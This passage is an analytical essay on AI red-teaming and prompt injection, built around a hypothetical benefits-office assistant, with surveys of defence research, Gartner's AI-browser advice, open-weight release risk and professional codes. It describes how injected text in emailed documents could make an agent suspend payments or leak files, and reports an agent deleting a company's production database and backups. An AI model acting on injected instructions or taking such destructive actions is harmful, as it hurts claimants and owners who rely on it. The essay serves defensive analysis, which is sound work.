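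Forty tasks is a small sample, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four setups. They think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so retraining fixed a few weaknesses and left others. If they are right, a vendor's claim to have trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the next attack.

The researchers then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard injections succeeded against the retrained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. That rate probably overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers chose tasks where simple attacks already worked against an undefended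 model. But the defence only makes a successful attack less likely and does not rule it out, as the remedy for SQL injection does.

Other defences block attacks but also keep the agent from doing its work. One filter, PromptGuard, discards any document it flags. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the new system, but the agent finished only about 16% of the users' real tasks. A benefits office with such a filter would need someone to read every discarded document, or claimants could lose their evidence.

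### The range of advice from repair to withholding

Even when testers can't recommend a complete repair, parts of the problem may be repairable. If an injection lets the assistant open another claimant's file, engineers can't guarantee that the model will ignore the injected text, but they can set the access controls to block the request. The testers should recommend these repairs first, because they take the office little effort and the testers can check them.

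Testers can also recommend measures that compensate for the flaw. David C prefers to constrain what a system can do with fixed rules rather than another language model, which may also be open to manipulation. He also recommends logging failed actions, because attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so staff may notice the early ones. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC called in August for sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tight access controls. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

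If these measures leave too much risk, the testers can recommend removing a permission. To estimate the possible damage, David C advises developers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends splitting up tasks so that no part has all three of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

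Removing a permission also prevents accidents. In May 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's explanation that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Without that permission, the same mistake would have done much less damage.

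Testers can also recommend limiting who uses a system and for what. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC New Zealand, 2026) is joint guidance that national cyber agencies published in May 2026. A blog post by the UK's NCSC, republished by New Business, summarised it as advice to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. If even a limited deployment is too risky, testers can advise the client to withhold the system and say what would have to change for them to reconsider that advice.

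The more restrictive the advice, the more benefits the client gives up, and testers know little about what those benefits are worth. Testers can show that removing a permission prevents a particular kind of damage, but only the deployment owner can say whether the system is still worth having without that permission.

### The benefits assistant with and without the power to suspend payments

Suppose the assistant can suspend any claimant's payment. By David C's method, the security firm should imagine that anyone who emails a document to the office can do so too. In the worst case, one email could stop all 40,000 payments.

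The office can greatly reduce this figure without improving the model. Engineers could restrict the assistant so that each document affects only the claim it belongs to. But a landlord or a former partner may have a reason to send documents about someone else's claim, and could send many. The office could also require a caseworker's approval after 20 suspensions in a day. An attack would then affect at most 40 households if staff noticed it within two days. The firm can test both limits and report that up to 40 households might temporarily lose their money, and that no known repair makes such an attack impossible.

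The rule from Willison and Bista leads to a stricter recommendation. A landlord has no authority to suspend a tenant's benefits, so the assistant shouldn't be able to suspend them while it reads the landlord's email. Since the assistant's job is to read documents from outsiders, it would never have this power when it needed it. The firm could advise the office to remove the power, or not to deploy the assistant if its supplier can't remove it. The head of the office could still decide that the two limits are enough, but she would know she was accepting a risk to as many as 40 households.

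Without the power to suspend payments, the assistant would flag doubtful documents for a caseworker to decide on. An injection could still make the assistant overlook a forgery or cast suspicion on an honest payslip, but no payment would stop until a caseworker had looked at the document. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports a similar view from the NCSC's Dave Chismon, that the lowest-risk actions to automate with AI agents in cyber defence are often those that advise a human. However, caseworkers with hundreds of flags a day may start to approve suspensions without opening the documents, and the assistant would then be suspending payments in practice. The firm could test for this by adding honest documents with false flags and counting how many lead to a suspension.

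The firm can recommend different treatment for the assistant's power to release payments and its power to suspend them, even though the same flaw affects both. The assistant might keep the power to release payments. An attacker could use it to steal money, but the £200 cap limits each theft, and the city bears the loss. If an attacker causes a wrongful suspension, a family may be unable to pay its rent.

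This advice does not settle whether the system should be deployed. If someone found a complete fix for prompt injection, the firm would have to withdraw its objection to the power to suspend, but the office would still have to decide whether software should have that power.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Security advice can also cover a whole class of deployments. In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told heads of corporate security that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Gartner used the term for browsers with an AI sidebar and an agent that can navigate and carry out transactions. The sidebar may send the contents of open tabs to the supplier's servers.

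Gartner called prompt injection the main new threat to these browsers, but it also based its advice on other concerns. The analysts worried that agents would book the wrong flights, and that employees would use them to complete compulsory security training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* quotes their warning that organisations with a low tolerance for risk may need to block the browsers for longer. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Dennis Xu, one of the analysts, describes how a company could start a pilot once the technology improves. It would choose employees who understand AI well, give them low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and have them watch the agent closely.

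One objection is that AI browsers are the wrong category to restrict. Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that, by Gartner's definition, Microsoft's Edge is also an AI browser and Google's Chrome is becoming one. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) adds that office and messaging programs now contain similar agents, which are also vulnerable to prompt injection. This is a good reason to restrict agents by what they can do, whatever program they run in, but it doesn't show that the browsers are safe. The article recommends that companies buy specialised security tools instead, and names several. Such tools may reduce the risk, but David C warns against any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection.

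Another objection is that employees get round bans. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. It also cites an NCSC warning that policies which don't meet business needs encourage such use. Testers who recommend withholding a system should therefore ask what people will use instead. If caseworkers would paste medical certificates into a public chatbot, providing a restricted assistant might be safer than providing no assistant.

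Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, would assess the risks of the particular AI services behind each browser rather than impose blanket bans. But two practitioners told TechNewsWorld that customers can rarely do this, because suppliers don't let them examine the models or how they process data. These customers can still control which accounts and data the agent can use.

### Releasing a model that nobody can recall

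The benefits office can switch off its assistant if the testers turn out to be wrong, but a developer can't switch off a model whose weights it has published. While the developer runs the model only on its own servers, it can filter requests, ban accounts, update the model or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can run the model without those filters and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people can keep using the old one.

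A test of the guardrails reveals little about what determined people could do with a published model, because they can remove its refusals. Testers also have to remove the refusals and measure what the model can then help someone do. If it can help with serious harm, the developer can't rely on the plan by Clymer and colleagues, which is to restrict access within a month of new evidence.

Suppose testers miss a dangerous capability that causes £1 million of damage a month. If the developer runs the model itself and withdraws it after two months, the damage is £2 million. If it has published the weights and people misuse them for three years, the damage is £36 million. Postponing publication also has drawbacks, but the developer can still publish later. An uncertain test result is therefore a stronger reason against publishing the weights than against offering a hosted service.

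Publication also has advantages. The benefits office could run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep claimants' medical certificates in the building. Researchers could study the model without the developer's permission. Publication may also add little risk if equally capable models are already public. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest public one, each release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

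Testers have fewer options to recommend when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The developer can't limit the model's permissions or monitor its use after publication, because whoever downloads it controls both. Testers can still advise the developer to remove the dangerous capability before publication, give the weights only to selected researchers, offer the model as a hosted service first, or withhold it. Selected researchers could leak the weights, so limiting access to them reduces but does not eliminate the chance of an irreversible release.

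### The objection that all software carries residual risk

A critic could reply that all software carries some risk that can't be removed. Companies use email even though some employees will fall for scams, and banks accept some fraud. If testers recommended withholding every system with an unrepairable flaw, they would oppose most useful technology, and clients would stop listening to them.

This is a good argument against an automatic rule, but David C doesn't propose one. He expects organisations to manage prompt injection as a residual risk, and suggests avoiding language models only where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. Someone still has to accept that risk, and the testers should describe it clearly enough for that person to understand it.

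Much of the residual risk in ordinary software comes from undiscovered flaws, which developers can usually repair once they are found. With prompt injection, testers already know what kind of attack to expect and that no complete repair exists. People who fall for scams are a closer comparison, but a trick that fools one caseworker may fail with the next. At the benefits office, a single model would read all the documents, so an attacker who found text that worked could reuse it until someone noticed.

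SQL injection also shows what can happen when developers release software without considering a known kind of attack. When these attacks peaked, in about 2010, many websites relied on SQL, and few of them had adequate protection. According to David C, it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks before safer defaults made the flaw rare. He fears that companies will repeat this with prompt injection, which has no complete remedy.

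## Do testers know enough to judge whether a deployment is justified?

A security test supplies only some of the information that the head of the benefits office needs to decide whether the assistant should suspend payments. She has to weigh what the office would gain against the possible harm, so she needs to know how likely and severe each harm is, who would suffer it, and what the office could do instead. She also has to ask whether the plan would violate a right that no gain could outweigh, such as a right to a hearing before losing an income.

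| Part of the judgement | Question at the benefits office | What a security test observes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | How many improper payments would the assistant stop, and how much work would it save? | Nothing |
| Probability and size of each harm | How often would attackers succeed, and how often would the assistant misread honest documents? | The success and reach of attacks, but not ordinary errors |
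| Who bears the harm | Would the loss fall on the city, or on families without savings? | Which accounts an attacker can reach, but not what a lost payment means to a household |
| The alternative | Would caseworkers do better, alone or with an assistant that only flags documents? | The security of an alternative, if the client has it tested too |
| Rights | Must someone hear the claimant before the office stops a payment? | Whether the system gives reasons and allows an appeal, but not what the law requires |

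### Two hundred wrong suspensions and no attacker

If the assistant misreads genuine payslips and wrongly suspends 0.5% of 40,000 monthly payments, 200 people lose money without any attack. Testers who send only forged payslips and hidden instructions would miss all of these errors.

The limit of 20 suspensions a day, which would keep an attack to about 40 households, wouldn't help either. If the assistant makes 100 correct suspensions a month as well as the 200 wrong ones, that is about 15 each working day, so no caseworker would have to approve any of them. Two out of three suspensions would be wrong because so few claimants deserve one, yet the supplier could truthfully advertise that the assistant leaves about 99.5% of honest claimants alone.

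Whether this is acceptable depends on the alternatives. The figures below are invented, but the head of the office would need real ones like them.

| Option | Correct suspensions per month | Wrong suspensions per month |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 50 | 60 |
| Assistant suspends payments | 100 | 200 |
| Assistant flags, caseworkers decide | 90 | 20 |

Compared with caseworkers alone, the assistant that suspends payments stops 50 more improper payments and 140 more proper ones. Each payment is £200, so the city saves £10,000 a month, while honest claimants go without an extra £28,000. The city eventually repays them, so its accounts show the saving but not the rent they missed. If caseworkers decide instead, they have to check 300 flagged documents a month. At 15 minutes each, this takes 75 hours, about half of a full-time job, and prevents 180 wrong suspensions.

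On these figures, the assistant shouldn't have the power to suspend payments, and a person can reach that conclusion without knowing anything about prompt injection. If the law guarantees claimants a hearing before their payments are suspended, the office can't suspend them automatically, even if the assistant makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

### Testing a product against its specification

One response is that testers should keep to questions they can answer well. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from Scale AI, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teaming research should put product safety specifications (statements of how a product should and shouldn't behave) and realistic threats before abstract social biases or ethical principles.

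Their main reason is that the same output can be harmless in one product and harmful in another. An assistant for novelists may need to describe crimes that a maths tutor for children should avoid. A specification lets testers define and measure breaches. Otherwise they have to rely on their own idea of harm, and the researchers doubt that people will ever agree on how a model should handle some political topics.

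They also want testers to examine the whole product, because a safe model can become dangerous once it can run code or make payments. A realistic threat model keeps testers from studying attacks nobody could carry out. The researchers add that safety research receives far less money than research on making models more capable, so red teams should concentrate on tests that help developers improve their guardrails cheaply.

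These priorities would serve the benefits office well in an ordinary security test. The firm can check whether the assistant ever suspends a tenant's payment because of a landlord's email. Checking whether the assistant "treats claimants fairly" would be much harder. But the paper is about research on guardrails, and its argument for clear tests doesn't imply that a hired tester should keep quiet about a bad deployment.

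A specification can also be wrong. Suppose the office tells the assistant to suspend payments to anyone whose latest payslip is above the income limit. A claimant who receives a year's back pay in one month would exceed the limit once but be as poor as before a month later. The assistant would follow its instructions and stop her payment, and a tester who looked only for breaches would report no fault.

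Wang, Knight and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want testers to look for gaps in the specification and to try to elicit harms that it doesn't mention. They also observe that a company may profit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for vulnerable users, and such a company has little reason to list addiction as a failure. They concede that testing against a policy may not capture the risks AI poses to society. They write that researchers who want to assess those risks should deliberately choose a normative standard and document how AI violates it. So testers may question a specification, but they need another source for what it should say.

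### Agreement about a risk and agreement about its price

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers to find out what red teams examine in practice. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the DEF CON contest, and their goals, teams and reporting differed widely. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to attack where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested.

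Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers proposed or used other remedies, such as further training. Feffer and colleagues found that both the exercises and the papers rarely or never mentioned refusing to deploy a model in certain situations. These findings don't show how often red-teaming prevents a release, because the cases came from published reports and news stories, and a developer that shelves a model has less reason to publish a report about it.

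They also sorted the papers by type of risk. They call a risk "consentive" if people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, whatever the context, as with leaks of private information. A risk is "dissentive" if people may disagree about either point, as with hate speech or pictures of blood. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. The researchers think too much effort goes into output that may be acceptable in some contexts, though they acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two types.

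Having testers judge consentive risks and the deployment owner judge the others wouldn't match what testers know. Almost everyone agrees that the office shouldn't withhold money it owes, but the security firm would still miss the 200 wrong suspensions. People who agree that a wrong suspension is bad may also disagree about whether stopping 90 improper payments justifies 20 wrong suspensions a month. More testing would make both numbers more accurate but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

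### Systems that don't work

Testers may not have to weigh a system's benefits against its costs if it brings no benefit at all. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that critics of AI often skip the question of whether a system works. If it doesn't, there is little benefit to weigh. Their examples include a facial recognition pilot by New York's public transport authority, which reportedly had an error rate of 100% and went ahead anyway.

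Another of their cases closely resembles the benefits office case. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. No attacker was involved. A reviewer who compared a sample of MIDAS's accusations with the case files could have found the problem without any theory of what the state owes the unemployed.

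Raji and colleagues identified ten kinds of failure in 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. Only one of the ten is failure under attack. The others include design mistakes, missing safety features, exaggerated vendor claims, and tasks that no system could perform, such as identifying criminals from their faces. A technically trained reviewer could check for many of these, but a penetration test normally covers only attacks.

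The 283 cases can't show how often AI systems fail, because the researchers chose cases in which the technology had failed. They also concede that some of their claims about impossible tasks rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds. In 2022 they treated fears about highly capable AI as premature. That view is harder to defend now that AISI reports models outperforming human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. But a model that gives excellent laboratory advice may still be bad at reading payslips, so the reviewer has to check the particular use.

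Problems with an AI product's functionality may appear only in real use, or take a different form there, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). If a system fails when tested on last year's documents, a reviewer has a good reason to object to its deployment. Success on those documents is weaker evidence in its favour, because next year's may be different.

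### The case against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to deploying a whole class of systems. Predictive optimization systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS, for example, predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend.

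The researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, selected eight consequential systems, and checked each for seven flaws. One flaw is that an accurate prediction may still lead to a bad decision. Developers may also predict a poor substitute for what they care about, or train the system on people unlike those it will judge. Many life outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, people may be unable to contest a decision, and people may change their behaviour to get a better score. The researchers found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems.

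Someone with the right data can check for several of these flaws. Optum's ImpactPro, for instance, chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs rather than their needs, although people who have trouble getting care may cost little because they go untreated. The US company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but a later study found 0.63. The score is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

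The objection about contesting decisions is as much about cost as about fairness. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a Dutch case in which an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. A proper appeals process takes staff time, which reduces the savings from automation. If each of the 200 wrongly suspended claimants at the benefits office appeals and a caseworker needs an hour per appeal, the office spends 200 hours a month correcting mistakes, whereas checking all 300 documents beforehand would take 75 hours.

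Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the developers and deployers of such systems should have to justify them, whereas until now civil society has had to prove the harm. They offer 27 questions to answer before deployment. A tester could ask a client these questions without knowing the answers, and a client who couldn't answer them would learn something useful.

Their evidence is uneven, however, because for many combinations of system and flaw they rely on research about similar systems or on their own analysis. They also acknowledge that a flawed system may be acceptable if every alternative causes serious harm, and that low stakes make a difference, as when a travel agency predicts who wants a holiday. The benefits assistant also doesn't quite fit their definition, because it judges whether claimants are currently entitled to money. It would fit if the office also used it to predict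 which claimants will commit fraud next year.

In their 2023 draft, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say more cautiously that the systems fail on their own terms. A technical reviewer is better placed to support the newer claim, because that involves comparing a system with its developer's own claims. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) reply that even an accurate, fair and efficient system leaves open who is entitled to make the decision.

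Other researchers have studied how to compare a system with alternatives. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) consider an agency that wants to find the people most in need of help and can improve its predictions or screen more people. They define the prediction-access ratio as the gain from a small expansion in screening divided by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. If the ratio is 3, the agency should screen more people unless this costs more than three times as much as improving the predictions.

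"The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off" uses a mathematical model and data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers to show that screening more people usually helps more than improving the predictions. The exceptions are systems that explain almost none or almost all of the differences in outcomes. The paper assumes, however, that selecting someone by mistake does no harm. This is reasonable if an agency uses the system to offer extra help, but not if a benefits office uses it to stop payments.

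An agency could also stop selecting individuals and give aid to whole groups, such as everyone in a poor district. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares the two approaches. In its model, aid to groups is more efficient when budgets are small, data is expensive, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. In both studies, the value of prediction depends on budgets, costs and how need is distributed, which an agency's own staff know far better than its security testers do.

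### Marginal risk and the benefits testers don't see

To estimate marginal risk, testers also need to know how much misuse happens without the system. Suppose 40 forged documents arrive each month, of which caseworkers miss six and the assistant would miss two. Using the assistant would reduce fraud by four cases a month. If hidden instructions, which wouldn't work on a caseworker, added three successful frauds a month, the total would be five, still one fewer than without the assistant.

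*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a six-step framework for AI models with public weights. The assessor specifies the threat, then examines the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The assessor then presents evidence of the risk the model adds, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Security testers can contribute to most of these steps, but they need help from people who know how much fraud or crime already occurs.

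Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. The biology trial with novices has since provided one baseline, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says most evaluations still lack a systematic one. It also warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because users can modify the model afterwards.

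Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk leaves out the benefits. The firm's testers would spend weeks watching the assistant leak certificates and accept forgeries, and might never see it take a minute to process an honest claim that used to take a week. They may also expect more blame for approving a system that later causes harm than for opposing one that would have helped. Both are reasons to suspect that testers would oppose deployment too often.

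Other incentives push testers towards approval. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending extreme measures such as blocking a release. An external firm may want the client to hire it again. All six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' survey found problems and none stopped a release, so there is no sign there that testers object too often, although the published reports may not record what individual testers advised. Since the bias could go either way, the head of the office can't correct for it by discounting every objection or every approval, but she can ask what the testers compared the system with.

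### Whether a mixed team would know enough

The office could add other people to the security firm's team. A caseworker would know how long it takes to restore a payment, a benefits lawyer would know when a claimant has a right to a hearing, and a statistician could compare the assistant's decisions on old documents with the correct ones. Someone who has lived on benefits could explain what happens to a family when the money arrives three weeks late. Together they could fill in most of the table of options, which the firm couldn't do alone.

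Experience with red teams suggests that testers should be chosen with some care. Feffer and colleagues point out that handpicked experts may reflect the biases of whoever picks them, while crowdworkers lack time and expertise. They think combining the two could help, but warn that "diversity" is often poorly defined and should relate to the risks in question. For the benefits office, a team of one security tester and a caseworker would be more useful than a team of specialists from five branches of computer security. Even if the team included a claimant, that person couldn't speak for all 40,000 claimants.

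Some of the missing knowledge doesn't exist yet. The team can't know how often the assistant will misread honest documents until someone runs it on a large number of them. The number of documents matters here, just as the number of attempts matters when testing attacks. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a trial with 100 honest documents will show no errors about 61% of the time. With 2,000 documents, the team should expect about ten errors and could roughly estimate the rate.

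Members of a mixed team may also disagree about what the numbers justify. The finance officer might accept 20 wrong suspensions a month to stop 90 improper payments, while the claimant thinks no family should lose its rent money because of a misread payslip. The caseworker may suggest a compromise, such as continuing to pay until an appeal is over. If they still disagree, the statistician can tell them how many families each choice would affect, but has no special knowledge of which choice is right.

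## Is it a security tester's place to question a deployment?

Even if the benefits office adds a caseworker, a lawyer and a statistician to the security firm's team, and together they can estimate what each option would do, it doesn't follow that the team should recommend one. An accountant who audits a restaurant may notice that the food is bad, but her report is about the accounts. Some critics of AI testing think testers are in a different position, partly because red teams originally had a much broader job.

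### Red teams that challenged plans

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union to help the government find weaknesses in its own strategy before a war exposed them.

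Israeli military intelligence misread Egypt's intentions before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. In 1974, on the recommendation of an inquiry, it set up a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, according to Al Majalla. People often call this department the devil's advocate unit. Its officers' job is to argue that their own colleagues are wrong, so they don't have to imitate an enemy.

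The US Army drew a similar lesson from Iraq, where its planners overestimated the Iraqi security forces and failed to foresee the scale of sectarian violence. In 2004 it founded a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach officers to recognise their biases and question assumptions. Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, took the school's two-week course. In *Red Team*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of his book launch, he says the school had officers read social theory and visit a museum to think about Mark Rothko's paintings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* reports that by 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were recommending that commanders have independent experts critique operations during planning.

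In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) describes serving on the red team of US Central Command when the command was planning for Afghanistan and Syria. In 2013 the command assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

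Gerber distinguishes this from war gaming, which tests a plan against what an adversary might do. A plan can do well in a war game and still depend on a false belief about an ally or about supplies. Similarly, the benefits office's assistant could withstand every attack in a penetration test even if the office was wrong to assume that most suspensions would be correct.

According to Gerber, the US military has since lost much of this capacity. The Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor. Many commands kept teams that imitate adversaries but disbanded those that questioned the command's reasoning. Cyber units now use the term "red team" for tests of network defences, and private companies use it for security audits.

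### Seven stages, starting with whether to use AI

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want AI red teams to take up the older job again. Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which also took part in the interview study of practitioners. The three complain that AI companies mostly look for flaws in finished models, and they propose that red teams also examine the whole system at seven stages of its life. The examples in the right-hand column apply their questions to the benefits office.

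| Stage | What the red team challenges | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI, and whom the project would affect | Could caseworkers catch as many improper payments by phoning claimants? |
| Design | How people and components will interact | Will caseworkers stop opening the documents? |
| Data | Whether the data represents the people concerned | Do the sample payslips include any from casual workers? |
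| Development | The security of code, tools and suppliers | Could a compromised software library change the assistant's decisions? |
| Deployment | How the system copes with real use and failure | Who pays claimants if the assistant stops working at the end of the month? |
| Maintenance | Whether staff would notice a gradual decline | What if a large employer changes the layout of its payslips? |
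| Retirement | What happens to users and stored data | Who deletes the medical certificates? |

At inception, the red team asks "Is AI actually necessary to solve this problem" and what motivates the people behind the project, and has them state what the system must never do. If the head of the benefits office had written at this stage that no family should lose its rent money because of a misread document, she might have decided, before signing a contract, not to let the system suspend payments.

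Majumdar and colleagues don't expect penetration testers to answer all of this alone. They assign flaws in the model to technical staff, conflicts with regulation to policy experts, and effects in practice to people who know the field. They say an organisation needn't act on every risk the red team finds. Their paper proposes this arrangement but doesn't test it. They concede that it would take a lot of coordination and that some methods from computer security may not transfer to AI.

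A sceptic can accept this history and still deny that it gives security testers a duty to question deployments. Barbers once performed surgery, and nobody expects them to do so now. If AI companies need someone to ask whether a project is sensible, they can appoint someone to do it.

Penetration testing has a narrower history than red teaming as a whole. Majumdar and colleagues write that in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems and identify weaknesses for others to repair. Organisations also hired "tiger teams" of experts to attack their defences. These testers took the system's existence for granted. In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. The report put people who attack computer systems in a different category from devil's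 advocates, who criticise an organisation's assumptions and plans.

Zenko (2025) makes the same distinction in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*. He now works for McChrystal Group, a consultancy that runs exercises to challenge strategies and plans, and he writes that such red teaming "is not the work of hackers" running penetration tests. The history is therefore good evidence that organisations need people to challenge their plans, but it doesn't show that those people must be penetration testers.

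Zenko would start red teaming as soon as someone can evaluate the idea, but the Defense Science Board warned that a heavy-handed red team may condemn a promising idea too early. At the benefits office, an early team could ask whether the office needed the assistant, but it couldn't yet count the assistant's errors.

### When a passed test looks like approval

Critics also worry that testers help legitimise systems that shouldn't exist. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) make this argument satirically in *A Mulching Proposal*. They pretend to have audited an algorithm for a company that turns old people into food. The algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social connections, checks photographs to see who looks over 60, and sends drones to collect them.

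The auditors apply a popular standard in AI ethics, which requires systems to be fair, accountable and transparent. They first find that the algorithm is biased, because it selects 44.6% of white men who aren't transgender to be killed, but less than 1% of some other groups. The company then adds data on 3,000 more people, which brings the rate for every group to between 41% and 57%. The rate for those white men is still 44.6%, so the company has made the algorithm fairer only by killing more people from other groups.

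To make the system accountable, the auditors give each person ten seconds to object to the drone. Relatives can appeal within 30 days, and if they win, the company sells them a replacement old person at a discount. To make the system transparent, the drone lists the variables behind its decision, and the company builds a website where the public can test their own photographs. With these changes, the system meets the standard much better than before.

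Near the end, Keyes and colleagues imagine readers objecting that murdering the elderly may be wrong however well the algorithm works, and that the auditors have given the company "the stamp of scientific approval". The auditors reply that they are only researchers, and that an inadequate framework would reflect badly on their field. A penetration tester could take the same view of the job, make sure that nobody can hijack the drones, and feel they had done nothing wrong.

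The satire shows, with a case no reader would dispute, that a system can pass a series of tests and still be indefensible, because the tests may leave out the main objection to it. But sensible people disagree about most real deployments, including the benefits assistant, and the satire is less helpful in deciding who should raise the objection in those cases. It also can't show how often an audit makes a bad system look respectable.

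There is some evidence that developers use tests for reassurance. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues observe that companies often advertise new AI products as red-teamed before release. OpenAI, for example, featured its red-teaming prominently when it announced its video generator Sora in 2024. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, says that red-teaming doesn't work when, among other conditions, someone intends it as a seal of approval.

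A firm can avoid much of this problem, without widening the scope of its work, by stating the limits of its report clearly. It could write on the first page that it tested whether outsiders can attack or deceive the benefits assistant, and that it didn't assess whether the office should let software suspend payments. Anyone who reads that page will know that the firm hasn't approved the deployment, but many people will see only the supplier's announcement that independent experts tested the product. The firm's contract should therefore also require anyone who advertises the test to quote the statement.

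However, a disclaimer would not excuse the tester who secured the drones, who should have refused the job. But refusal is a poor general remedy, because the people a tester is worried about may be worse off without the test. If the benefits office is going to use the assistant anyway, 40,000 claimants benefit if someone checks that strangers can't read their medical certificates.

### What professional codes require

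A tester who foresees harm may have a duty to mention it, even if the contract doesn't cover it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, tells members in its 2018 Code of Ethics to report any signs of risk in a system that might result in harm. If the people in charge do nothing, members may have to blow the whistle, although the ACM warns that careless reports can also do harm. It also tells members to evaluate systems thoroughly, including their impacts and possible risks. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, puts protecting society ahead of serving clients in its code.

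These duties could easily apply at the benefits office. Suppose the security firm includes 400 genuine payslips among its forgeries to check that the assistant doesn't reject everything. The assistant accepts 398 and wrongly suspends two payments. The contract covers only attacks, so these errors fall outside it. But two errors in 400 would mean about 200 in 40,000, and a tester who noticed this and kept quiet would be ignoring a clear sign of harm. Two errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so the firm should report them as a warning and recommend a larger trial.

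Reporting the two payslips is a much smaller task than judging the deployment. The ACM code also tells members to work only in areas where they are competent, and a penetration tester may know nothing about benefits law or how caseworkers perform. A tester can follow both rules by reporting what happened, explaining why it matters, and leaving the judgment about deployment to people who know more. The codes therefore support testers who report a particular harm, but they don't require a review of the client's plans in every security test.

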